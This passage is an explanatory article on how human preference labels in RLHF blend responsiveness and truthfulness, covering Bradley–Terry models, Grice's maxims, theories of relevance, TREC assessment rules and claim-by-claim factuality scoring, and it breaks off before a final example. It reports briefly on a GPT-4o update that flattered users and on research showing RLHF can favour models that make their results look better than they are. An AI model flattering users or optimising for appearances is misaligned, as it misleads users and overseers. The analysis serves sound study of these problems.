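# Responsiveness and truthfulness in human preference judgments of model answers

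## What a preference label records

A preference label records that a person read two answers to the same prompt and judged one better or called them tied. Companies that build language models collect many of these labels and use them to train their models to give the kind of answer people choose. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT. The people who judge the answers are called raters, and they may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary users.

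A rater may choose an answer because it addresses the question, because what it says is true, or for both reasons. Responsiveness is the degree to which an answer addresses the question, and truthfulness is the factual accuracy of its content. An answer can have either quality without the other. Truthfulness also differs from honesty, because it can be measured by comparing the answer with the facts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with what the model "believes", which nobody can observe directly.

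A preference label does not include the rater's reason for the choice. People who train or test models on such data face the practical question of how raters trade responsiveness against truthfulness, and how far that can be inferred from their choices.

### Collecting the labels

In the simplest interface, a rater sees a prompt and two answers side by side and clicks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the common variants. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. Developers often reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser before training. Some chat products show a user two answers in the middle of a conversation and ask which is better. Others collect feedback without a comparison, by asking for a thumbs-up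 or thumbs-down on a single answer.

Ranking several answers at once is quicker than comparing them in pairs. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for OpenAI's InstructGPT models and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

Preference labels are relative. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative rather than correct in an absolute sense, and sometimes both are wrong. People also make these judgments under particular instructions and often in a hurry, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Developers now get many of their labels from AI models, though according to Lambert the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

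### From labels to a model's answers

Training requires scores for far more answers than people could judge, so developers fit a reward model: a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Usually it is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a score instead of the next word. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons:

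P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

For each label, the developer computes the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice and takes its negative logarithm as a penalty. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. The developer then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences enter, adding ten points to every score would change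 no prediction, and a high score means that an answer is likely to beat the other answers, not that it is good.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model then writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, since enough training on an imperfect score can raise the score without improving the answers.

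Companies combine several such signals, and the combination affects how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which recorded whether users approved of an answer. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the release started.

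### Two qualities in one formula

To ask what raters reward, one can open up the single score and write it as a weighted sum of the two qualities. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w_R·ΔR + w_T·ΔT)

ΔR is the responsiveness of answer A minus that of answer B, and ΔT is the same difference for truthfulness. The weights w_R and w_T express how strongly each difference affects the rater's choice. Their ratio, w_T/w_R, is the trade-off weight. A ratio of 0.5 means that one step in truthfulness counts half as much as one step in responsiveness. The ratio depends on the size of a step on each scale, so it is meaningful only once both scales are fixed.

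The formula is a special case of a model that Bower and Balzano call "Bradley–Terry with features" in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020). A shoe's features, for example, might be its cost, width and material.

The example question is "How tall is the Matterhorn?" The mountain is 4,478 metres tall and lies on the border between Switzerland and Italy. Four answers cover every combination of responsiveness and truthfulness, where 1 means the quality is present and 0 means it is absent.

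| Name | Answer | Responsive (R) | True (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right height | "The Matterhorn is 4,478 metres tall." | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong height | "The Matterhorn is 4,874 metres tall." | 1 | 0 |
| True location | "The Matterhorn is on the border between Switzerland and Italy." | 0 | 1 |
| False location | "The Matterhorn is on the border between Austria and Italy." | 0 | 0 |

A rater with w_R = 2 and w_T = 1 cares about both responsiveness and truthfulness, but more about responsiveness. If this rater compares the wrong height (A) with the true location (B), then ΔR = 1 − 0 = 1 and ΔT = 0 − 1 = −1. The weighted sum is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the rater should pick the wrong height in about 73 of 100 such choices.

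That pair is crossed, meaning one answer is more responsive and the other more truthful, so the rater has to give up some responsiveness or some truthfulness. A comparison with a second rater, whose weights are swapped (w_R = 1, w_T = 2), shows that the other five pairs are different. The last two columns give the probability that each rater picks the first answer of the pair.

| Pair | ΔR | ΔT | Responsiveness first | Truth first |
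|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right height or false location | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right height or wrong height | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| True location or false location | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Right height or true location | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Wrong height or false location | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Wrong height or true location | 1 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The two raters behave identically when choosing between the right height and the false location, so no number of labels on that pair would distinguish them. On the four pairs that differ in one quality, both raters usually make the same choice and differ only in how often they make mistakes. They usually choose different answers only on the crossed pair.

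Economists have long tried to avoid this when designing discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people pick between options with different attributes. *Using discrete choice experiments to measure preferences* (van den Broek-Altenburg and Atherly, 2020) advises leaving out any choice with a "dominant" option, because people don't have to make a trade-off and so their answers give no information about one. *Patient preferences for key organizational features of primary cardiovascular care in Quebec*, which reports a survey of this type, defines an option as dominant if it is at least as good as another on every attribute. By that definition, five of the six Matterhorn pairs have a dominant answer.

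The rule is slightly too strict for raters who sometimes pick the worse answer. How often a rater prefers the wrong height to the right one indicates the size of w_T, and a similar count for a pair that differs only in responsiveness indicates the size of w_R. But this evidence comes entirely from the raters' mistakes, and it depends on the logistic curve describing those mistakes well. If all the weights were ten times larger, both raters would pick the better answer in each of the five pairs more than 99.99% of the time, but the crossed pair would still distinguish them completely.

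Comparing the wrong height with the true location reveals only the difference between the weights. A rater with weights of 5 and 4 also picks the wrong height 73% of the time, although the trade-off weight is now 0.8 rather than 0.5. Adding labels that compare the right height with the wrong height distinguishes the two raters, since the first picks the right height 73% of the time and the second 98%. This agrees with Bower and Balzano's proof that the weights can be recovered only if the pairs differ in enough independent directions, which for two qualities means at least two. Estimating the weights from labels collected for another purpose is harder.

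All of this assumes that the formula is roughly right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind Bradley–Terry, including that a single number determines preference and that it doesn't matter which annotator judges, and notes that they are often violated in practice. Bower and Balzano add that people may compare two items only on the features that stand out between them, in which case the effective weights change from pair to pair.

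### Values, perceptions and facts

The discussion so far assumes that the rater knows how tall the Matterhorn is. Most people don't, and a rater can reward only the accuracy they perceive. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes the general point using the "lens model" from the psychology of judgment, in which a judge infers the qualities of a thing from cues rather than observing them directly. The cues for responsiveness are good because the question and the answer are both on the screen, but the mountain's true height is not. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) argues that annotators look for shortcuts and so rely more on surface properties such as fluency than on factual accuracy, which takes effort to check.

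Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this into the mathematics. Their rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses by how good each option is on average under that belief. For two qualities the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w_R·ΔR′ + w_T·ΔT′)

where the primes mark differences as the rater perceives them. With truth scored as 0 or 1, the perceived accuracy of an answer is simply the probability the rater gives to its being true.

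A single label mixes together how much the rater values responsiveness and truthfulness (w_R and w_T), the differences the rater perceives between the answers (ΔR′ and ΔT′), and the actual differences (ΔR and ΔT). To determine ΔT, someone has to look up the mountain.

Two raters might choose between the right height and the wrong height for different reasons. The first cares a great deal about truth but has no idea which figure is correct and thinks them equally likely, so ΔT′ = 0. The second knows the height but does not care about truth, so w_T = 0. The two answers are equally responsive, so ΔR′ = 0 and the formula gives σ(0) = 0.5 for both raters. The first rater needs a reference book and the second needs a different instruction, but we would need information beyond their labels to tell which rater failed to detect the error and which was indifferent to it.

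A rater can also judge the false answer more likely to be true. Suppose one answer states the wrong height flatly, while the other gives the right one as "I believe it is about 4,478 metres, but I am not certain." A rater who takes confidence for knowledge might give the wrong figure a 60% chance of being correct and the right one 20%, so ΔT′ for the right height is −0.4. Giving truth more weight then makes this rater less likely to choose the right height, which wins 40% of the time with w_T = 1 and 12% with w_T = 5.

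*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that "a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong." If this happens often, the reward model gives high scores to confident wording, and reinforcement learning makes such wording more common, even where the model has no good grounds for it. More labels of the same kind do not help. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the model whose behaviour looks best to the rater. If that is not the model that behaves best, it makes its results look better than they are, gives up some real performance to make a good impression, or does both.

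*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces plausible falsehoods partly to benchmarks that give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting uncertainty. Preference labels that reward confident errors also encourage guessing, and users have little defence against the result. Someone who asks for the height of the Matterhorn usually doesn't know it, and is no better placed than the rater to notice that 4,874 metres is wrong.

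## Deciding whether an answer responds to the question

Each of the four Matterhorn answers had a responsiveness of either 1 or 0, but many answers are harder to score. "More than 4,000 metres" gives some of what the asker wanted, while "I can't help with that" gives none. "Do you mean the mountain or the ride at Disneyland?" could be the best possible reply or could waste the asker's time. To score such answers, a rater needs a definition of responsiveness that can be applied without knowing which answers are true. Philosophers and linguists have proposed several, and the people who tested early question-answering systems had to write one that assessors could use.

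### Grice's maxims

The philosopher H. P. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, describes conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each remark to serve the purpose of the exchange at that point. He sorts these expectations into four categories of "maxims":

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
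- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Grice compares conversation to helping someone bake a cake. A helper who hands over salt when the baker needs sugar breaks the equivalent of Quality (truthfulness), and one who hands over a good book breaks the equivalent of Relation (relevance).

Grice's category of Quality corresponds to truthfulness, although its two specific rules concern the speaker's beliefs and evidence rather than the facts. Grice considers ranking Quality above the other maxims, which matters to anyone combining verdicts on truthfulness and responsiveness. The other three categories together cover responsiveness, as some faulty answers to "How tall is the Matterhorn?" illustrate.

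| Maxim | An answer that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Relation | "The Matterhorn is on the border between Switzerland and Italy." |
| Quantity (too little) | "It is more than 4,000 metres tall." |
| Quantity (too much) | "It is 4,478 metres tall", followed by a history of its climbers |
| Manner | "Its height in metres is 78 more than 4,400." |
| Quality | "It is 4,874 metres tall." |

Grice doubts that giving too much information is a separate fault. It might only waste time, though it can also raise side issues or make the listener look for a point that isn't there. He suspects that a proper account of relevance would already exclude the surplus. Wordiness falls under Manner because it adds words without adding information. Faults of Manner affect responsiveness only if they keep the reader from the answer. Most people can add 78 to 4,400, so the sum in the table still answers the question,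 though in bad style.

Listeners also use the maxims to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner." The reply is relevant only if the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver takes that as part of the message. A rater should count such obvious implications as part of an answer.

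Grice's maxims sometimes conflict. Someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the traveller needs. Grice explains that the speaker doesn't know the town and so couldn't say more without breaking the maxim of Quality. The speaker has done nothing wrong, but the answer is still incomplete, so a rater judging responsiveness can record it as incomplete without deciding why.

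Grice did not define "be relevant". He found it very difficult to say what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. Later theorists made the idea more precise by defining relevance in terms of the question being answered.

### Three accounts of relevance

A tourist in Zermatt has a few minutes before a train leaves and asks, "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" Only two shops, a kiosk and a bookshop, are close enough.

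**Questions as sets of answers.** Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that the meaning of a question is the set of statements that count as answers to it. The set for the tourist's question includes "The kiosk sells Italian newspapers" and "The bookshop sells Italian newspapers." Either statement answers the question, and if both are true, the person replying can give either one.

Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, require more, namely that a complete answer settle the matter for every shop. They treat a question as a partition, which divides all the ways the world could be into non-overlapping groups, one for each complete answer. Two shops give four groups: both sell Italian newspapers, only the kiosk does, only the bookshop does, or neither does. A complete answer leaves one group, while a partial answer rules out at least one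 but leaves several. "The kiosk sells them" rules out two of the four, so it is partial. "The kiosk is painted green" rules out none, so it is not an answer. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* treats Hamblin's approach and the partition approach as the starting points of two families of theories.

Groenendijk and Stokhof call a statement relevant if it gives at least a partial answer to the question, whether or not it is true. They treat truth as a further condition for a good answer. A rater can also separate the two by supposing that an answer is true and asking how much of the question it would then settle. If the question is "How tall is the Matterhorn?", the answer "The Matterhorn is 4,874 metres tall" is false but fully responsive, because it would settle the question if it were true.

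How much an answer settles also depends on what the asker already knows. "The shop opposite the church" is a complete answer for a tourist who knows which shop that is and is sure that no other sells the newspaper. A tourist who doesn't know where the church is has to ask that next, but it may be easier to find out. Groenendijk and Stokhof call a reply that leads to a more manageable question an indirect answer. They exclude indirect answers from their definition of relevance because they have no proper formal treatment of them, though they acknowledge that the exclusion is incorrect.

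**The question under discussion.** *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012) represents a conversation as a stack of questions that the participants have agreed to answer, with the current one on top. A statement is relevant if it gives at least a partial answer to the top question, directly or by implication. A question is relevant if it belongs to a strategy for answering the top question. "Do you have time to walk to the bookshop?" gives the tourist no information about newspapers, but it could help the other person find a useful answer.

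A reply can also respond to a larger question lower in the stack. In Roberts's example, two people wonder what kinds of seafood John will eat, and one asks whether he is allergic to clams. If the other replies that John keeps kosher, the allergy question remains open, but they can drop it because they have a partial answer to the larger question. Similarly, someone might tell the tourist, "There's a free copy in your hotel lobby." This does not say where to buy a newspaper, but it answers the larger question of how to get one.

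**The asker's decision.** Robert van Rooij, writing as van Rooy, in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, starts from the reason for asking. People ask questions because they have to decide something, and an answer is valuable if it leads them to a better choice. The value of a reply C is

value(C) = max_a EU(a | C) − EU(a\* | C)

EU(a | C) is the expected utility of action a once the asker has learned C, meaning the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The action a\* is the one the asker would have chosen without the reply. The formula compares the expected utility of the best action after the reply with that of a\*, both calculated given C.

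Suppose the tourist thinks the chance of finding an Italian newspaper is 60% at the kiosk, 50% at the bookshop and 10% in the lobby, and treats these as independent. The tourist has time to try only one place. If getting a newspaper is worth 1 and missing out is worth 0, each action's expected utility is its chance of success, so the original plan is to go to the kiosk.

After hearing "The bookshop sells them", the tourist is certain of succeeding at the bookshop and sees a 0.6 probability of succeeding at the kiosk, so the reply is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The same calculation gives the values of the other replies.

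| Reply | Groups left, out of four | Type of answer in the partition | Value to the tourist |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only the kiosk sells them." | 1 | complete | 0 |
| "The kiosk sells them." | 2 | partial | 0 |
| "The bookshop sells them." | 2 | partial | 0.4 |
| "The kiosk doesn't sell them." | 2 | partial | 0.5 |
| "There's a free copy in your hotel lobby." | 4 | none | 0.4 |

### Answering the words or meeting the need

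The partition and the decision account differ most on the first and last rows. "Only the kiosk sells them" answers the question completely but doesn't help a tourist who was going to the kiosk anyway. The reply about the lobby doesn't answer any part of the question as worded, but it helps the tourist get a newspaper.

The formula assigns zero to a reply that confirms the tourist's plan, which is a weakness in a measure of responsiveness. The reply raises the tourist's estimated chance of success from 0.6 to 1, but the formula counts only changes of action. If the probabilities for the two shops were swapped, the tourist would have planned to visit the bookshop, and "Only the kiosk sells them" would be worth 1. A rater sees the same question and reply in both cases and cannot tell which shop the tourist planned to visit.

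Usefulness also depends on truth. The formula treats a reply as something the tourist learns, but if "The bookshop sells them" is false, a tourist who believes it will go to the wrong shop. Raters who ask "Would this help?" will therefore mark false answers down for responsiveness as well as truthfulness, and the two scores will no longer be separate. It is safer to start with what information was requested, then judge whether the answer would provide it if true.

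The asker's need still helps determine what they are asking for. The tourist needs only one place that sells Italian papers, so "The bookshop sells them" is sufficient even though it counts as a partial answer under the partition. A newspaper distributor who asks the same question to find out which shops stock Italian papers wants all of them. Van Rooy points out that calling the short answer "partial" misses this difference. If someone in a crowd asks who has a light, "John hasn't got one" is logically a partial answer, but it doesn't help the smoker.

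The asker's need can also justify extra information. Groenendijk and Stokhof prefer the less informative of two answers that settle a question equally well, so they would prefer "The kiosk sells them" to "The kiosk sells them, but it closes in two minutes." But the longer answer is better for a tourist who is about to stop for coffee.

An indirect reply such as the one about the lobby needs its own label, so that a rater can record that it does not answer the question as asked but appears to meet the need behind it. If raters simply called it unresponsive, they would group it with a remark about the colour of the kiosk. Calling it fully responsive would reward a model for changing the question whenever it can guess at a purpose, and such guesses can be wrong, since the tourist may want a newspaper to take home. With a separate label, people who use the labels can decide how much credit such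 a reply deserves.

### The rules used in the TREC evaluations

Assessors have applied a definition of responsiveness on a large scale in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TREC's question-answering track began in 1999 and tested whether computer systems could find short answers in a collection of documents, mostly news articles. NIST's assessors took the role of users and judged whether each answer was right.

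They had to decide what to do with answers that contained the right words or digits but did not quite answer the question. Their rules covered several cases:

- **Units.** An answer needs the appropriate unit. If the question asks for a sum of money, "500" is not responsive where "$500" is.
- **Commitment.** A list of candidates that leaves the choice to the reader is not responsive, so "4,478 or 4,874 metres" would fail.
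- **Entity.** A question about a famous thing refers to the famous thing. The height of the Matterhorn means the height of the Alp, not of the replica at Disneyland. Voorhees and Dang, in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, give the similar example of the Taj Mahal casino.
- **Time.** The context fixes the period. In a series of questions about France winning the football World Cup, "Who was the coach of the French team?" means the coach in 1998, Aimé Jacquet.

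The rules about entity and time establish which question is under discussion, much as in Roberts's account. The rule about commitment is stricter than the logical definition of a partial answer, which would accept "4,478 or 4,874 metres" because it rules out every other height. The stricter rule prevents a system from earning credit by copying out every number in an article and leaving the reader to find the right one.

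By 2002 the assessors were choosing among four verdicts, and the 2005 track used the same four with slightly different names.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example for the height of the Matterhorn |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (2005: incorrect) | The answer contains no right answer or is not responsive | "4,874 metres" |
| Not supported | The answer is right, but the document returned with it does not support it | "4,478 metres", with an article about skiing that never gives the height |
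| Not exact | The answer is right and supported, but the text includes something extra or lacks a part | "4,478 metres, first climbed in 1865" |
| Right (2005: correct) | The text is exactly the right answer, and the document supports it | "4,478 metres", with an article that gives the height |

The verdict "wrong" covers both false answers and unresponsive ones. Of the four Matterhorn answers, the false height, the true location and the false location would all receive it, although they fail in different ways. Even someone who reads an answer may not be able to tell why it failed. "45 metres" is false if it refers to the mountain, but it is roughly the right height for the ride at Disneyland. TREC's judgments were meant to show only whether the system had found what the user wanted. Like a preference label, the verdict "wrong" does not separate responsiveness from truthfulness.

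### How much assessors disagree

Voorhees and Tice (2000) had several people judge the answers from the first TREC question-answering track and found legitimate differences of opinion about which were correct, even though the questions were short and factual. They argue that evaluations must accommodate these differences because users of the systems will disagree in similar ways. In the 2005 track, two assessors independently judged each answer to a factual question, and a third person resolved any disagreements.

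Assessors disagreed about individual answers, but replacing one assessor's judgments with another's changed the ranking of systems little. A strict assessor tends to lower every system's score, and many individual disagreements cancel out over a whole test. In *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Evaluation* (2000), Voorhees and Tice report no serious flaws in the method, although they suggest redefining the task to more closely match what real users do.

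A ranking of models can be stable even when some of the individual judgments behind it are unreliable. Someone comparing two models over hundreds of questions can therefore tolerate many disputed judgments, but someone who needs a pair in which one answer is clearly more responsive needs a reliable judgment of that pair.

Disagreement is likely to grow when a question does not specify what counts as an answer. TREC 2005 also asked systems for "other" interesting information about a topic, such as the Louvre or Hurricane Mitch. An assessor divided the information into small facts, called nuggets, and marked some as vital. The score combined recall, based on how many nuggets an answer contained, with a rough measure of precision based on its length. Precision was 1 if the answer stayed within an allowance of 100 characters per matched nugget. Otherwise, it was the allowance divided by the answer's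 length.

The combined score, with P for precision and R for recall, was

F = 10·P·R / (9·P + R)

An answer that contains every vital fact but is twice as long as its allowance has R = 1 and P = 0.5, and scores 0.91. A concise answer that contains only half of the vital facts has R = 0.5 and P = 1, and scores 0.53. The formula penalises missing information far more heavily than excess length, which is consistent with Grice's doubt that saying too much is much of a fault.

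As an experiment, a person at the University of Maryland also wrote answers to these open-ended requests. The answers scored only 0.299 on average, compared with 0.248 for the best automatic system. Voorhees and Dang suggest that people differ in what they find interesting, though the human answers also lost credit for repeating information from earlier questions. Raters can expect similar trouble with prompts such as "Tell me about the Matterhorn", because people don't agree on which facts a complete answer must include.

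### An ordered set of checks

The theories and the TREC rules suggest five checks for a rater, in this order:

1. **Establish the question.** Use the whole conversation to work out the entity, the period, the kind of information requested, and whether the asker wants one example or all of them.
2. **Suppose that everything in the answer is true.** This keeps suspected errors out of the judgment of responsiveness.
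3. **Decide how much of the question the answer would then settle:** all of it, a part that the asker could use, or none. Count obvious implications, but not a choice that the answer leaves to the reader.
4. **If it settles nothing, record what the answer does instead.** It may decline, ask for clarification, meet the need in another way, or answer a different question.
5. **Consider length and clarity last.** Record them separately, and lower the responsiveness score only if they keep the reader from finding or understanding the answer.

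The order matters most for checks 2 and 3. If the question is "How tall is the Matterhorn?", a rater who looks for errors first may give "4,874 metres" a low score for responsiveness because it is false. The checks give the following results for this question.

A **partial answer** might be "Between 4,000 and 5,000 metres." If true, it rules out most heights but leaves a wide range, so the rater records a partial answer at check 3. A child drawing the Alps may need nothing more exact, in which case check 1 would already have established that a rough figure is enough. The rater does not have to decide whether the answer is vague because of caution or ignorance.

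An **over-long answer** could give the height in its first sentence and then describe the first ascent for 500 words. The rater marks it as fully answering the question at check 3 and notes the excess at check 5. If the height appears only in the middle of the story, a lower responsiveness score is reasonable. Mistakes in the story count against truthfulness, even though nobody asked for the story.

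How the rater records a **refusal** depends on its exact wording. "I can't help with that" and "I don't know" give no information about the height, so the rater records at check 4 that the answer declines. Grice calls this "opting out", meaning that the speaker makes it plain that they will not cooperate as the maxim requires. "Nobody has ever measured the Matterhorn" is instead a claim about the world. In Roberts's account, a question leaves the stack when the participants answer it or establish that they cannot. If the claim were true, the asker would have a reason to stop looking, so the rater should record that the answer calls the question unanswerable.

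In TREC, a system could return "NIL" to claim that the document collection contained no answer, and assessors judged that claim right or wrong. NIL was correct for 17 of the 362 factual questions in 2005. The two most accurate systems each returned NIL for nine of those 17. The published precision figures imply that one of them returned NIL about 14 times in total and the other about 61 times, so most of the second system's NIL answers were wrong.

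A **clarifying question** also leaves the asker without an answer, but it can be a sensible step towards one. The rater can test this by imagining the possible replies. "Do you mean the mountain or the ride at Disneyland?" is useful if the conversation leaves both readings open, because the two have very different heights. If the asker has just been discussing the Alps, check 1 rules out the ride and the question only causes delay. "Would you like that in metres or feet?" is rarely worth asking, since the model could give both.

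An **answer to a neighbouring question** is easy to mistake for a responsive one. Listeners often miss the switch, so the rater has to compare the reply with the question's original wording. For example, "The summit is nearly 2,900 metres above Zermatt" is about the right mountain and uses the right unit, but people who ask how tall a mountain is normally want its height above sea level, not above a village. Logically, the reply is a partial answer because it rules out every height below 2,900 metres, but that is of little use to the asker. Someone who knows Zermatt's altitude could add the two figures, so for that person the reply is an indirect answer. For an ordinary asker, the rater records at check 4 that it answers a different question.

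## Deciding whether an answer is true

Raters assume that everything in an answer is true when they judge its responsiveness, but check it against the facts when they judge its truthfulness. A map is enough to check "The Matterhorn is 4,874 metres tall". Checking is harder if the answer cites a source, makes ten statements, or is only roughly right.

### Truth, honesty and support

A statement is true if it matches the facts, honest if the speaker believes it, and supported if the source given with it backs it up. A statement can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose three people tell a tourist the height of the Matterhorn, and each hands over a page as evidence.

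| The speaker | The page | True | Honest | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it is 4,874 metres, wants to deceive, and says "4,478 metres" | An article about skiing that gives no height | yes | no | no |
| Believes it is 4,874 metres and says so | The same article | no | yes | no |
| Knows it is 4,478 metres but says "4,874 metres" | A guidebook with a misprint | no | no | yes |

Raters can't record honesty for a language model, but researchers use the word anyway, often to mean something else. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) had models play a tour guide who advises tourists on which mushrooms to pick, and scored a statement +1 for honesty if it was true and −1 if it was false. The prompt gave the value of each kind of mushroom, so it supported any true statement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge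 that their notion of honesty is therefore close to support. The difference between truth and support matters for most questions, because they don't come with all the relevant facts.

True answers with sources that don't support them are common enough to distort test results. TREC's question-answering evaluations labeled such answers "not supported". *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* (Lin, 2005) gives the example of a system that was asked for the first black heavyweight champion. It correctly named Jack Johnson, but its document said only that Joe Louis was the first African-American since Johnson to get near the title. An earlier system, which took answers from the web and then looked for a news article to support each one, found no such article for about a quarter of its correct answers. If 75 of 100 correct answers have support, counting the unsupported ones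 as well raises the score from 75 to 100, an increase of a third.

### GopherCite: plausible, supported and false

The opposite case, a false answer backed by a source, occurred in an early attempt to make models cite evidence. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google Search. Raters saw two answers to a question, each with its quotation, and judged whether each answer was "plausible" and whether it was "supported". Then they picked the one they preferred.

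The instructions defined a "plausible" answer as a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation, and ruled out answers that were off-topic or incoherent. "Plausible" was therefore close to "responsive", and did not mean "probably true". An answer was "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true.

Some answers were supported but implausible, and others were the reverse. GopherCite's answer to why strawberries have their seeds on the outside was that they are the only fruit that does. Its quotation stated the same thing, so the answer was supported, but it explained nothing and raters marked it implausible. Another question asked for the date on which the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match. The model gave a date, which is the right kind of answer, but its quotation from the poem contained no date.

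In a study by Menick and colleagues, raters judged 80% of the best model's answers to a filtered set of factual Google queries to be plausible and supported. The study also used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions chosen because they invite popular misconceptions. Raters first judged whether these answers were plausible and supported, with the quotations in view. They also judged whether the same answers were truthful, this time without the quotations but with the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers. They rated 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported but only 22.4% truthful, so at least 36.9% were plausible and supported but not truthful.

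In one of these, the model answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims weren't literally true. The instructions told them to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false, but their training examples had not covered slogans, satire or fiction. Menick and colleagues also point out that hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a model that must quote something can support the false answer more easily than the true one.

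TruthfulQA is deliberately hard, and the gap would be smaller on ordinary questions. But the gap is still large enough that a supported answer can't be assumed true without also checking the source.

### How reliably people judge support

TREC now runs a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems look up documents and write long answers that cite them. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors' judgments with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems. Each judge read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then rated the passage's support for the sentence as full, partial or none.

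The assessors and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 sentences. Chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, given how often each of them used each label. The 56% figure compares people with a model, so it doesn't measure how often two people would agree. Thakur and colleagues also report 72% agreement on another 4,165 sentences, but those covered different topics, and the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. The higher figure could come from easier topics or from assessors deferring to the model.

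Another person then judged 537 sentences on which the assessors and GPT-4o had disagreed. Among those that the assessors had labelled without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor only 31%. These figures cover only disputed sentences, so they don't show how often the assessors and GPT-4o were both wrong when they agreed.

Some of the assessors' mistakes were oversights, such as missing a supporting statement in the middle of a long passage. In other cases, assessors marked a sentence as fully supported when nothing in the passage supported it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these assessors relied on what they already knew about the topic. If so, the assessors were judging whether the sentence was true, even though their training and instructions concerned only the passage.

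In the 2025 track, a model's judgments again ranked the systems much as people's did, but its scores were higher. A support score of 1 would mean that the cited passages fully supported every sentence. The system with the best support score, "no-llm-refined", got 0.84 from human assessors and 0.95 from the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same system came last of 20, with a score of 0.06, when assessors checked whether answers contained the vital information. A system can therefore cite its sources faithfully and still leave out nearly all the vital information. The system that did best on vital information, with 0.39, scored only 0.36 for support. The assessors judged support and content on overlapping but not identical sets of about 20 requests, so small differences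 mean little, but these differences are not small.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so one verdict on the whole answer loses information. The usual remedy has three steps. A person or model splits the answer into claims that each contain a single piece of information, checks every claim against a trusted source, and reports the share that passed:

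precision = true claims / all claims

"True" here means "supported by the source used for checking", so the score is only as reliable as that source. FActScore, a well-known version of the method, was designed for biographies. A later version, VeriScore, skips statements that nobody could check, such as opinions.

Suppose someone asks "How tall is the Matterhorn?" and a model replies:

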